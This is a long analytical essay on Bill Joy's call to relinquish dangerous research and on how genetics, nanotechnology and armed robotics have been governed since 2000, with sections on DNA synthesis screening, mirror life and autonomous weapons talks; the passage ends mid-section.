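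Joy later set out a more detailed programme in *The Washington Post*, and the physicist Freeman Dyson quoted it in *The New York Review of Books* in 2003. Scientists and company leaders would vow not to work on weapons of mass destruction. An international body would examine the dangers of new technologies in public, and companies would have to insure against the harm they caused. Governments would put some knowledge under international control because it was too dangerous to sell, and researchers would stop pursuing the most dangerous knowledge. The controversy was over the control of knowledge, not compulsory insurance, which is ordinary commercial regulation.

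### The case for limits

Joy's argument has four premises:

1. A self-replicating organism or machine could do harm that nobody could reverse.
2. One person or a small group could cause that harm.
3. Defences would arrive too late or would be as dangerous as the threat.
4. Governments have shown with biological weapons that they can give up a dangerous technology.

He concluded that people should stop the most dangerous research before anyone completes it.

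Two of the replies concern irreversible harm. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown, a longtime research head at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studies how organisations use information, point out that nothing replicates without a suitable environment. A tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums has spread over the seabed off France and California, but only because it found a suitable habitat with no predators. Artificial replicators would be even more fragile. Brown and Duguid quote the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who expected such replicators to work only in carefully controlled surroundings, so whoever controlled the surroundings would control the machine.

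This reply is good for nanomachines, since one that could survive outdoors would be very hard to make, but poor for pathogens, because evolution has already produced viruses that live in people. Brown and Duguid add that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own habitat. Even with that limit, the 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people.

Dyson thought societies had faced irreversible dangers before. In 1644 the poet John Milton urged the English Parliament to let printers publish without a licence and to act against harmful books only after publication. Parliament had some reason to be afraid, because religious wars were killing people across Europe and nobody could recall a book once it was out. Dyson proposed reading Milton's speech with the word "experiment" in place of "book".

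The analogy is weakest in the case that worried Joy, because punishment afterwards is little use if the first offence kills millions. Dyson's own best example also supports limits set in advance. In the 1970s biologists halted gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules, then banned the most dangerous experiments outright, before anyone had been hurt. Dyson therefore seems to object to government censorship more than to advance limits themselves. He was summarising a debate with Joy at Davos in 2001, where the organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position.

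There was less disagreement about what individuals might do. Kurzweil expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. Brown and Duguid were more hopeful because scientists in different laboratories constantly monitor each other's work. This monitoring should catch a careless researcher more often than a malicious one with lawful access to pathogens. The FBI believed the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had such access. However, Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons suggests that Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies was at least premature.

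Joy discussed defences by analogy with the American missile shield of the 1980s, quoting the writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke thought local defences might let through only a few percent of missiles, but that a shield for the whole country was nonsense. Letting through a few percent is worse with replicators, because even one can multiply.

Kurzweil answered by pointing to computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but he estimated, without giving a calculation, that antivirus defences had kept the damage below 0.1 percent of the benefits of computing. He expected a far more intense response to anything lethal.

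A more intense response can still be too slow. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial that December. That was extraordinarily fast by past standards, but the official death toll had already reached about 1.5 million. Joy was right to worry about timing, but his claim that defences would be as dangerous as the threat looks wrong for biology, because vaccines and air filters would make poor weapons. The claim fits Drexler's proposed swarm of defensive nanomachines much better, and Joy extended it to genetics with little argument.

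Biological disarmament is a precedent for giving up a technology, but a limited one, because the United States closed a programme it did not expect to need. Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to enhance human beings, argued in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that if governments could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, there was little hope of stopping companies and hidden groups from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He overstated the failure, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Dyson argued more convincingly that an imperfect ban can still be useful. He granted that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but thought the world was far better off with the treaty, because without it other countries would have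 no legal ground for complaint.

### Joy's answers on privacy, trade secrets and inspection

Joy expected strong resistance to inspections because people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. He offered them no particular safeguard. He argued that everyone needed the protection inspections would provide, and that people should ask how much they wanted still more knowledge and things if pursuing them risked total destruction.

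He was a little more specific about trade secrets, proposing new protections for intellectual property. The idea makes some sense, because a company with a strong patent loses less when an inspector sees its process. But the drug companies that later fought inspections were worried about losses that patents do little to prevent, such as the theft of a vial of bacteria.

He thought the world was fortunate to have already done much of the relevant work on inspection for the Biological Weapons Convention. But that convention had no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed 15 months after his essay appeared. His plan required inspectors in industries that had even more to keep secret.

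Joy also observed that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. If all nanotechnology were banned, any nanotechnology laboratory would be a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel reasoned the same way about enrichment plants in 1946. A ban on one kind of nanomachine would deprive society of much less, but inspectors would have to work out what each laboratory was building.

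### Can society act as the brake?

Brown and Duguid thought Joy saw nothing that could slow these technologies because he looked only at the technologies themselves. Their argument was roughly that forecasts usually fail when they consider a technology in isolation, because consumers, courts, regulators and protesters change its course. They thought these groups were already slowing the technologies Joy feared, and that exaggerated warnings can do harm. They concluded that society should build better institutions rather than assume that it must either give up whole fields or perish.

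Many technology forecasts have failed. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would power homes and cars within his lifetime. In 1974, nuclear experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about 100 by then.

Their main evidence that a technology can be slowed was genetically modified food. Its advance looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years European governments were putting up legal barriers, Indian protesters were attacking seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, a modified corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when StarLink turned up in other crops.

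Brown and Duguid cited Thomas Malthus as an example of the harm that warnings can do. Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outrun food. By his figures, population would have grown 256-fold by about 2000 and food production only ninefold. World population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Yet his reasoning helped justify harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain. Brown and Duguid feared that people who overestimated new dangers might come to see civil liberties as a luxury.

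This argument is persuasive for products that people can see and refuse, such as modified corn, but people can't refuse a pathogen that somebody makes in secret. The backlash was also against food, whereas Joy had said that his own concern with genetic engineering was the narrower one of an engineered plague. Public pressure clearly slows some work, but not necessarily the most dangerous work.

Brown and Duguid's own forecasts also had mixed success. They doubted that machines would soon converse or learn in any significant way, and they cited a robotics conference in 2000 at which experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Language models now converse fluently, and few experts would give that rating today. Scepticism about forecasts should therefore extend to confident reassurances as well as confident warnings.

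They wanted "radically new institutions" built with as much energy as the technology, and Joy's proposed international body would presumably be one. The main difference is that Joy wanted to decide in advance that some knowledge was off limits, while they hoped institutions could adjust as problems appeared.

### Broad and narrow relinquishment

Kurzweil called the disagreement one of "granularity". A society could give up technology altogether, as the Unabomber wanted, or a whole field such as nanotechnology, or only particular devices and experiments within a field. He rejected the first two and supported the last, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment.

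The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology, proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Another safeguard was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a nanomachine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. If the operators stop transmitting, the copying stops. This safeguard is not available for ordinary organisms, because their cells carry their own instructions in DNA.

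Kurzweil opposed broad limits partly because of the benefits that would be lost. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same methods. He also thought a broad ban would fail, because nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry rather than from a single project. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

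Joy could reply that he did not propose to stop all of genetics, only technologies that are "too dangerous". But his essay names three enormous fields as the danger and never lists the research that should stop, which made it easy for critics to attack the broadest version of his proposal.

Merkle made the most extreme version of the claim about underground work in an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He argued that relinquishment is useless unless it is 100 percent effective, because if it is 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will be the only ones with the technology.

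This claim is too strong. Suppose a ban stops 9,999 projects out of 10,000. For the total risk of an accident to stay the same, the last project would have to be 10,000 times as dangerous as the average one was before. That could happen if the other projects had been building the defences, which is what Merkle and Kurzweil were worried about. In that case, the ban should exempt defensive work, and the question is whether anyone can separate it from the rest. In biology this is often hard, because researchers may need to study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine against it.

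The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical example of banned work continuing in secret, and it was a vast state enterprise rather than the work of a small terrorist group. Bans may therefore leave dangerous work mainly to governments willing to cheat, at least while the work still needs large organisations.

Another objection is that broad limits would need a very intrusive government. In More's view, they would lead to authoritarian control and fail anyway, though he left the full argument for another essay. Kurzweil later argued similarly in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt these technologies. But the narrower limits he favored would also require some intrusion. In 2000 he wanted regulators to oversee the work and accepted computer-assisted police surveillance, and he admitted that balancing this against privacy would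 be a profound challenge.

In a letter printed among the *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil wrote that narrow limits would buy time to develop defences. He did not think they would solve the problem by themselves.

### More's case for going faster

More went further than Kurzweil and wanted open societies to speed up. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief costs little and might bring an infinite reward. If extinction is bad enough, almost any precaution can seem worthwhile. But the precaution also has to work. In symbols, a ban is worth having only if

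$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > B$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of catastrophe without the ban, $p_1$ is the chance with it, $L$ is the loss and $B$ is the benefit given up. Joy's essay is mostly about $p_0$ and $L$. More thought that $p_1$ might well be higher than $p_0$, because a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave powerful tools with the hateful and ambitious. In that case even an enormous $L$ does not help Joy.

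More also put a much higher value on $B$. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because they are used to it, so in his view every year of delay means a great many deaths. Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, had a milder worry about lost benefits. He welcomed Joy's warning but asked whether a similar fear was already keeping people from making good use of nuclear power.

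Evidence could not fully settle More's disagreement with Joy, because More valued challenge and the drive to overcome human limits. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. Most people would probably not go that far. His practical position was more moderate, and he accepted voluntary limits on inherently dangerous methods where safer ones existed.

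The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, in remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, doubted that anyone could estimate these quantities. He argued that people cannot agree whether cars have been good on balance, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. This argument works better against a verdict on all of genetics than against narrow limits, since nobody needs a full account of biotechnology's future to decide against making smallpox more contagious.

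### Where Joy and Kurzweil agreed

In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and the US government put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) reports that Kurzweil called the decision extremely dangerous and wanted the data removed at once. About a week later he and Joy wrote an article for *The New York Times*.

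Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the virus's genome "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought publishing it was worse than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because making a virus requires no rare material like plutonium or enriched uranium, and because a contagious virus could kill tens of millions of people or more, while a bomb in a modern city might kill a million.

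Kurzweil and Joy proposed narrow limits. Scientists could still study influenza and publish particular insights, such as which mutation helped to make the virus so deadly, but would share the full sequence only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

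Joy and Kurzweil had each moved somewhat towards the other's position. Joy, who had been so pessimistic about defences in 2000, was now asking for more work on them, and Kurzweil was asking for limits on information as well as on devices. They had little left to argue about in cases where the danger was specific and the useful findings could mostly be separated from it.

Those who favoured publication answered that open data would help scientists everywhere to detect and resist the next pandemic. A US government advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the research and supported publication, and the journal *Science* had made release of the sequence a condition of printing the paper. The genome is still public, and no one is known to have used it in an attack. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, since 21 years without a known attack would also be likely if the yearly risk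 were small but real. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that the data would be hard to withdraw after release. A limit of this kind therefore has to apply before publication, and Dyson opposed such prior restraint.

### What if nuclear weapons had been easy to make?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case for control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

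Bostrom's thought experiment changes one fact about physics so that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Suppose Szilard had discovered this in 1933. He could not explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret, but if he kept quiet, they would have no reason to stop their own work. The United States might close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some of them would figure it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries by searching houses and paying informers. In Bostrom's more pessimistic version, society collapses to the point where nobody can assemble a bomb.

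The experiment removes the very thing that made nuclear control possible, the cost of fissile material. It leads to Bostrom's hypothesis, which can be set out as an argument:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. (He defines devastation as at least 15 percent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.)
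2. The present conditions are that states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, that no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when the stakes are high, and that among billions of people a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
3. Nobody can realistically stop all technological development or change everyone's motives.
4. So if the hypothesis is true, lasting safety requires far more effective policing, far stronger global governance, or both.

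Bostrom considers it an open question whether the first premise is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The numbers show why he ends up with surveillance. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. In a world of 8 billion that is 8,000 people. If every one of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent, 80 cities would still be lost. For a 90 percent chance of losing none, the police would have to stop each attacker with a probability of

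$$0.9^{1/8000} \approx 0.999987$$

assuming that the attempts are independent. No police force comes close to this. Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch whatever it flags. At $140 per person a year, this would cost about 1 percent of world output.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely right, but having fewer potential attackers reduces the risk less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with an unknown technology. If the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, halving the potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 cuts the risk by only about 8 percent,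 which is in line with Bostrom's own guess of 5 or 10 percent.

The better objection is to the first premise. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The thought experiment shows that a black ball is conceivable, but it does so by removing every practical obstacle at once. Weapons of mass destruction have so far needed scarce materials, big organisations or rare skills. This might be luck, as Bostrom thinks, or it might be hard to do enormous damage without a large effort. Self-replicating organisms are the obvious exception because they multiply without further human effort, so Bostrom's argument is strongest in biology.

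Bostrom calls broad relinquishment a non-starter and thinks that a permanent end to invention would be a catastrophe. But he favours narrow limits, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA so that laboratories do not need their own synthesis machines. More generally, he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against.

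He also lists the dangers of the alternative. Universal surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He doesn't say whether these dangers outweigh the benefits, but he points out that waiting for proof could mean waiting too long, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a discovery might give only weeks of warning. The same reasoning could justify almost any emergency power, which is a good reason to want strong evidence for the first premise.

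If Bostrom is right, refusing to limit dangerous research could eventually require much more intrusive government than a few early limits would. This also complicates the objection that limits require intrusive government.

### The facts in dispute

Values account for some of the disagreement, especially More's. Most of the rest depends on five questions of fact:

- **How much can a small group do with published knowledge?** If the work still needs years of hands-on skill, governments can watch a fairly small number of people and laboratories. If it does not, controls on equipment and materials will fail.
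- **Can an artificial replicator survive outside a laboratory?** Viruses already can. For nanomachines and robots, Joy's case depends on a capability that nobody had demonstrated when he wrote.
- **Can defences keep up?** The relevant measure is how many people a new pathogen would kill before a vaccine or other protection reached most of the population.
- **Can anyone separate the dangerous work from the useful work?** Narrow limits are cheap where this is possible, as Kurzweil and Joy thought it was for the 1918 genome. Where it is impossible, a limit either forfeits the benefits or leaves the danger in place.
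- **Who carries on after a ban, and how far do they get?** If a few isolated groups continue slowly, the ban has bought time. If a hostile government continues at full speed, it may have made things worse.

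## How have genetics, nanotechnology and robotics been governed since 2000?

In 2000, Joy described genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as "almost exclusively" the work of companies. He was wrong about who paid for the research, because governments were spending heavily on all three.

The US government spent about $2.7 billion, in 1991 dollars, on the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the laboratory that did roughly a third of the sequencing. Celera Genomics, the project's commercial rival, spent about $300 million and relied partly on the project's data. Public and private spending were more even across medical research as a whole. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, had a budget of nearly $18 billion, while the leading American drug companies spent about $26 billion on research.

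Nanotechnology fit Joy's description even less. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, shortly before Joy's essay appeared. The initiative received $464 million in 2001 and more than $40 billion in total by the mid-2020s. The consultancy Lux Research estimated that governments still supplied more than half of the world's nanotechnology research funding in 2004.

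Factory robots were an ordinary commercial business, but governments were essentially the only buyers of military robots. The Pentagon's spending on drones rose from $284 million in 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010, and for 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds. Some of this money contributed to civilian products. The engineer who led the winning team in the Pentagon's 2005 race for driverless cars later started Google's self-driving car project.

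Joy was closer to the truth about products. Companies sold the modified crops, the medicines and the robot vacuum cleaners, and they usually owned the inventions behind them. The Manhattan Project's contractors had also worked with public money, but the government kept what they made. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and small companies have generally been able to own and license what they invent with federal grants. The weapons therefore differ from the later technologies more in who owned the results than in who funded the work.

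Public funding also gave governments a means of control that Joy made little of, since a funder can attach conditions to its grants.

### Asilomar and the conditions on grants

Biologists had worked under such conditions since the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger, so riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and host bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also decided that a few experiments should not go ahead.

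The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Every institution doing the work had to set up a safety committee and could lose its grants if it broke the rules. After Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980, the NIH took away some of his funding.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry but passed none. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and a few cities, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them mandatory by local law.

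Asilomar shows that scientists will accept a pause and then follow safety rules when their funding depends on it. It is also often cited as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. No one has traced an epidemic to gene splicing, but this is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it sounds, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. The organisers also left deliberate misuse, which was what worried Joy, off the agenda.

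### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory that needs a particular gene can send the sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. This saves researchers a lot of time, but it means the supplier may be the last party able to stop a dangerous order.

Companies acted on the risks of synthetic DNA before governments did. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus chemically, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that private groups had developed screening software by the middle of the decade. Embarrassment probably also pushed companies to act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, mention a 2006 case in which a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer. Several large suppliers formed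 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and voluntarily agreed on common checks. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. Their staff also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. A supplier that can't resolve a concern should refuse the order and report it.

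In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money, so grant holders would have to buy from suppliers that screened. In the first stage, suppliers would check sequences of 200 or more units (the "letters" of DNA), and the minimum would later fall to 50. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, before the first stage had taken full effect. He gave officials 90 days, but they took 18 months.

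The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 units or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. The purchasing rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software has not approved.

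The main change is that someone will now test whether the screening works, whereas under the 2024 rules suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The rules elsewhere are looser or unfinished:

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
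|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal funding policy | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want their business | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Two bills in Congress | Suppliers generally, whoever the buyer is | Not passed |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
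| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published |
| China | No national rules | Nobody, though some large suppliers follow the consortium's standards | No mandate |

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Nothing requires a supplier to screen every customer, though one might do so to avoid running two systems. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening at all.

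Biosecurity researchers cautiously welcomed the policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in *China Science Daily*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for the many already in use but does not require them to.

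The evidence that voluntary screening worked is poor. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. They also describe a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory and ordered material that should have raised an alarm. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. The new American policy might do better, but nobody will know until NIST has tested the suppliers.

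Screening only some DNA suppliers is also less useful than inspecting only some chemical factories. If inspectors visit a tenth of all factories at random, every factory that cheats risks being caught. DNA buyers choose their supplier, so even if nine suppliers in ten screened perfectly, someone who knew about the tenth could order there. Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep that business, so US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This seems likely for large suppliers, but the incentive will not reach small ones that have no American customers.

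Unlike the drug companies that fought inspections, many DNA suppliers want compulsory rules. In June 2026, the heads of several American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for legislation, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen bear costs that less careful competitors avoid. The chemical industry had a similar reason to support wide inspections in 1991.

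### Research that scientists decline to do

Screening is meant to keep materials from the wrong buyers while leaving people free to do the research. Joy's relinquishment would have stopped some research, and governments have taken small steps towards this, again through funding. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then allowed them case by case from 2017. A stricter policy followed in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that there are "categories of research too risky to pursue".

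"Mirror life" is the purest recent example of relinquishment. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make such a cell, warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to support the attempt. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already given up her own project.

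This is what Joy had asked for, at least on a small scale. Scientists identified a self-replicating danger in advance and proposed not to create it. Relinquishment was also about as easy here as it could be, because the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, no company was selling anything that depended on one, and they exempted individual mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines. It is harder to decide how early to stop, since some of the intermediate steps are useful in themselves and chemists who work on them disagree about where the line should be.

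Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but nobody could have by now, so this doesn't show that the call against making them has worked. The call has no legal force, and it will be tested most if the work becomes cheap enough for a small group to do without a grant.

### Did anyone build a molecular assembler?

Joy's fears about nanotechnology depended on assemblers that could copy themselves, and scientists already disagreed about whether such machines were chemically possible. The chief sceptic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon.

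Smalley made two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. To control a chemical reaction, he argued, an assembler would have to manage every atom near the reaction site, which would take many tiny arms. Because the arms are also made of atoms, they would not all fit ("fat fingers"). Atoms would also stick to the arms and could not always be released in the right place ("sticky fingers").

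Drexler replied that he had never proposed picking up atoms one at a time. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in a chosen position and orientation, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells from instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble things without fingers.

In their final exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley argued that the ribosome works in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon chip. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would work more like a factory, with conveyors carrying the parts. Smalley thought this ignored how reactions happen, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

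Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley asked a good question about the chemistry, and Drexler had no experiment to answer it. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and recommended experiments.

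Twenty years later, nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely by about 2020. Chemists have built molecular motors and small DNA devices, and physicists can move single atoms with a microscope, but only slowly and under very controlled conditions.

Governance may have contributed to this, but technical difficulty is the likelier explanation. Other governments and private investors were free to fund assembler research, and an assembler would have been enormously valuable to whoever built it first. Still, Drexler complained in 2004 that the leaders of the American nanotechnology programme had dismissed his ideas partly to protect their budget from public alarm. If he was right, fear of "gray goo" led the largest funder to quietly relinquish the most worrying line of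 research.

By then Drexler himself had backed away from his warnings about gray goo. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, he argued that nobody would need free-roaming replicators, because a fixed factory with specialised parts would be more efficient and, like a printer, could not run wild. They thought an accident very unlikely, since a machine able to live off its surroundings would take deliberate and difficult engineering. Drexler regretted the attention the phrase "gray goo" had drawn. He did not rule out such a machine, but he thought other dangers, such as new weapons, deserved more concern.

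### Nanomaterials and chemical law

Most of the nanotechnology that companies sell consists of very small particles, fibres and coatings in products such as sunscreens, batteries and tyres. These materials can't replicate themselves, but they may be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same substance are not. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused changes in mice resembling the early effects of asbestos.

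Governments regulated nanoscale materials through existing laws on chemicals, food and cosmetics. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to report voluntarily which nanoscale materials they made. After a year 29 companies had done so, and the agency estimated that about 90 percent of the materials likely to be on the market had not been reported. A similar British scheme received about a dozen submissions. In 2017 the EPA made reporting compulsory.

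The EPA had more success with new substances, because American law already required companies to notify the agency before making them. By the mid-2010s it had reviewed more than 160 nanoscale materials, often permitting them with limits on use or workers' exposure. The European Union has required cosmetics labels to identify nanomaterials since 2013, and since 2020 it has required companies registering a chemical to supply separate safety information for its nanoscale forms. In 2022 the EU banned the food additive titanium dioxide, a white pigment made partly of nanoscale particles.

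This is normal product regulation, and it seems to work reasonably well as that. Regulators can make companies disclose what they sell and can take a product off the market. The regulation was not a test of Joy's argument, because the self-replicating products he feared never came to market. If they had, a law that relies on manufacturers notifying regulators would have done little about a product made in secret.

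### Armed drones

Joy's contrast between military and commercial technology has held up worst in robotics. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan in 2001, and for some years very few countries could do anything similar. A private company built the Predator, but governments decided who could buy it.

The main international restraint was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal export control arrangement whose members are supposed to refuse almost all sales of drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For a time the United States turned down requests for armed drones from countries including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Both then bought them from China, which does not belong to the regime. Turkey does belong, but its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries too little to fall under the strictest rule. From 2020 the United States interpreted the limits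 more loosely, partly to win back sales. The controls probably slowed the spread of the largest drones, but they did not keep armed drones to a few countries.

In the war in Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have attached explosives to small drones that cost a few hundred dollars and are made largely from the same motors, cameras and batteries as hobby drones. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its products kept arriving through other countries.

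Most of these drones still have a human pilot. Because jamming can cut the radio link, manufacturers have added software that follows a chosen target for the last part of the flight. Software that chooses the target is a fairly short step from there. Activists say drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, although not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

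### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN uses the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

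In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for negotiations to begin by the end of the year. A conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November was to decide whether to start them.

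The main military powers wanted different things:

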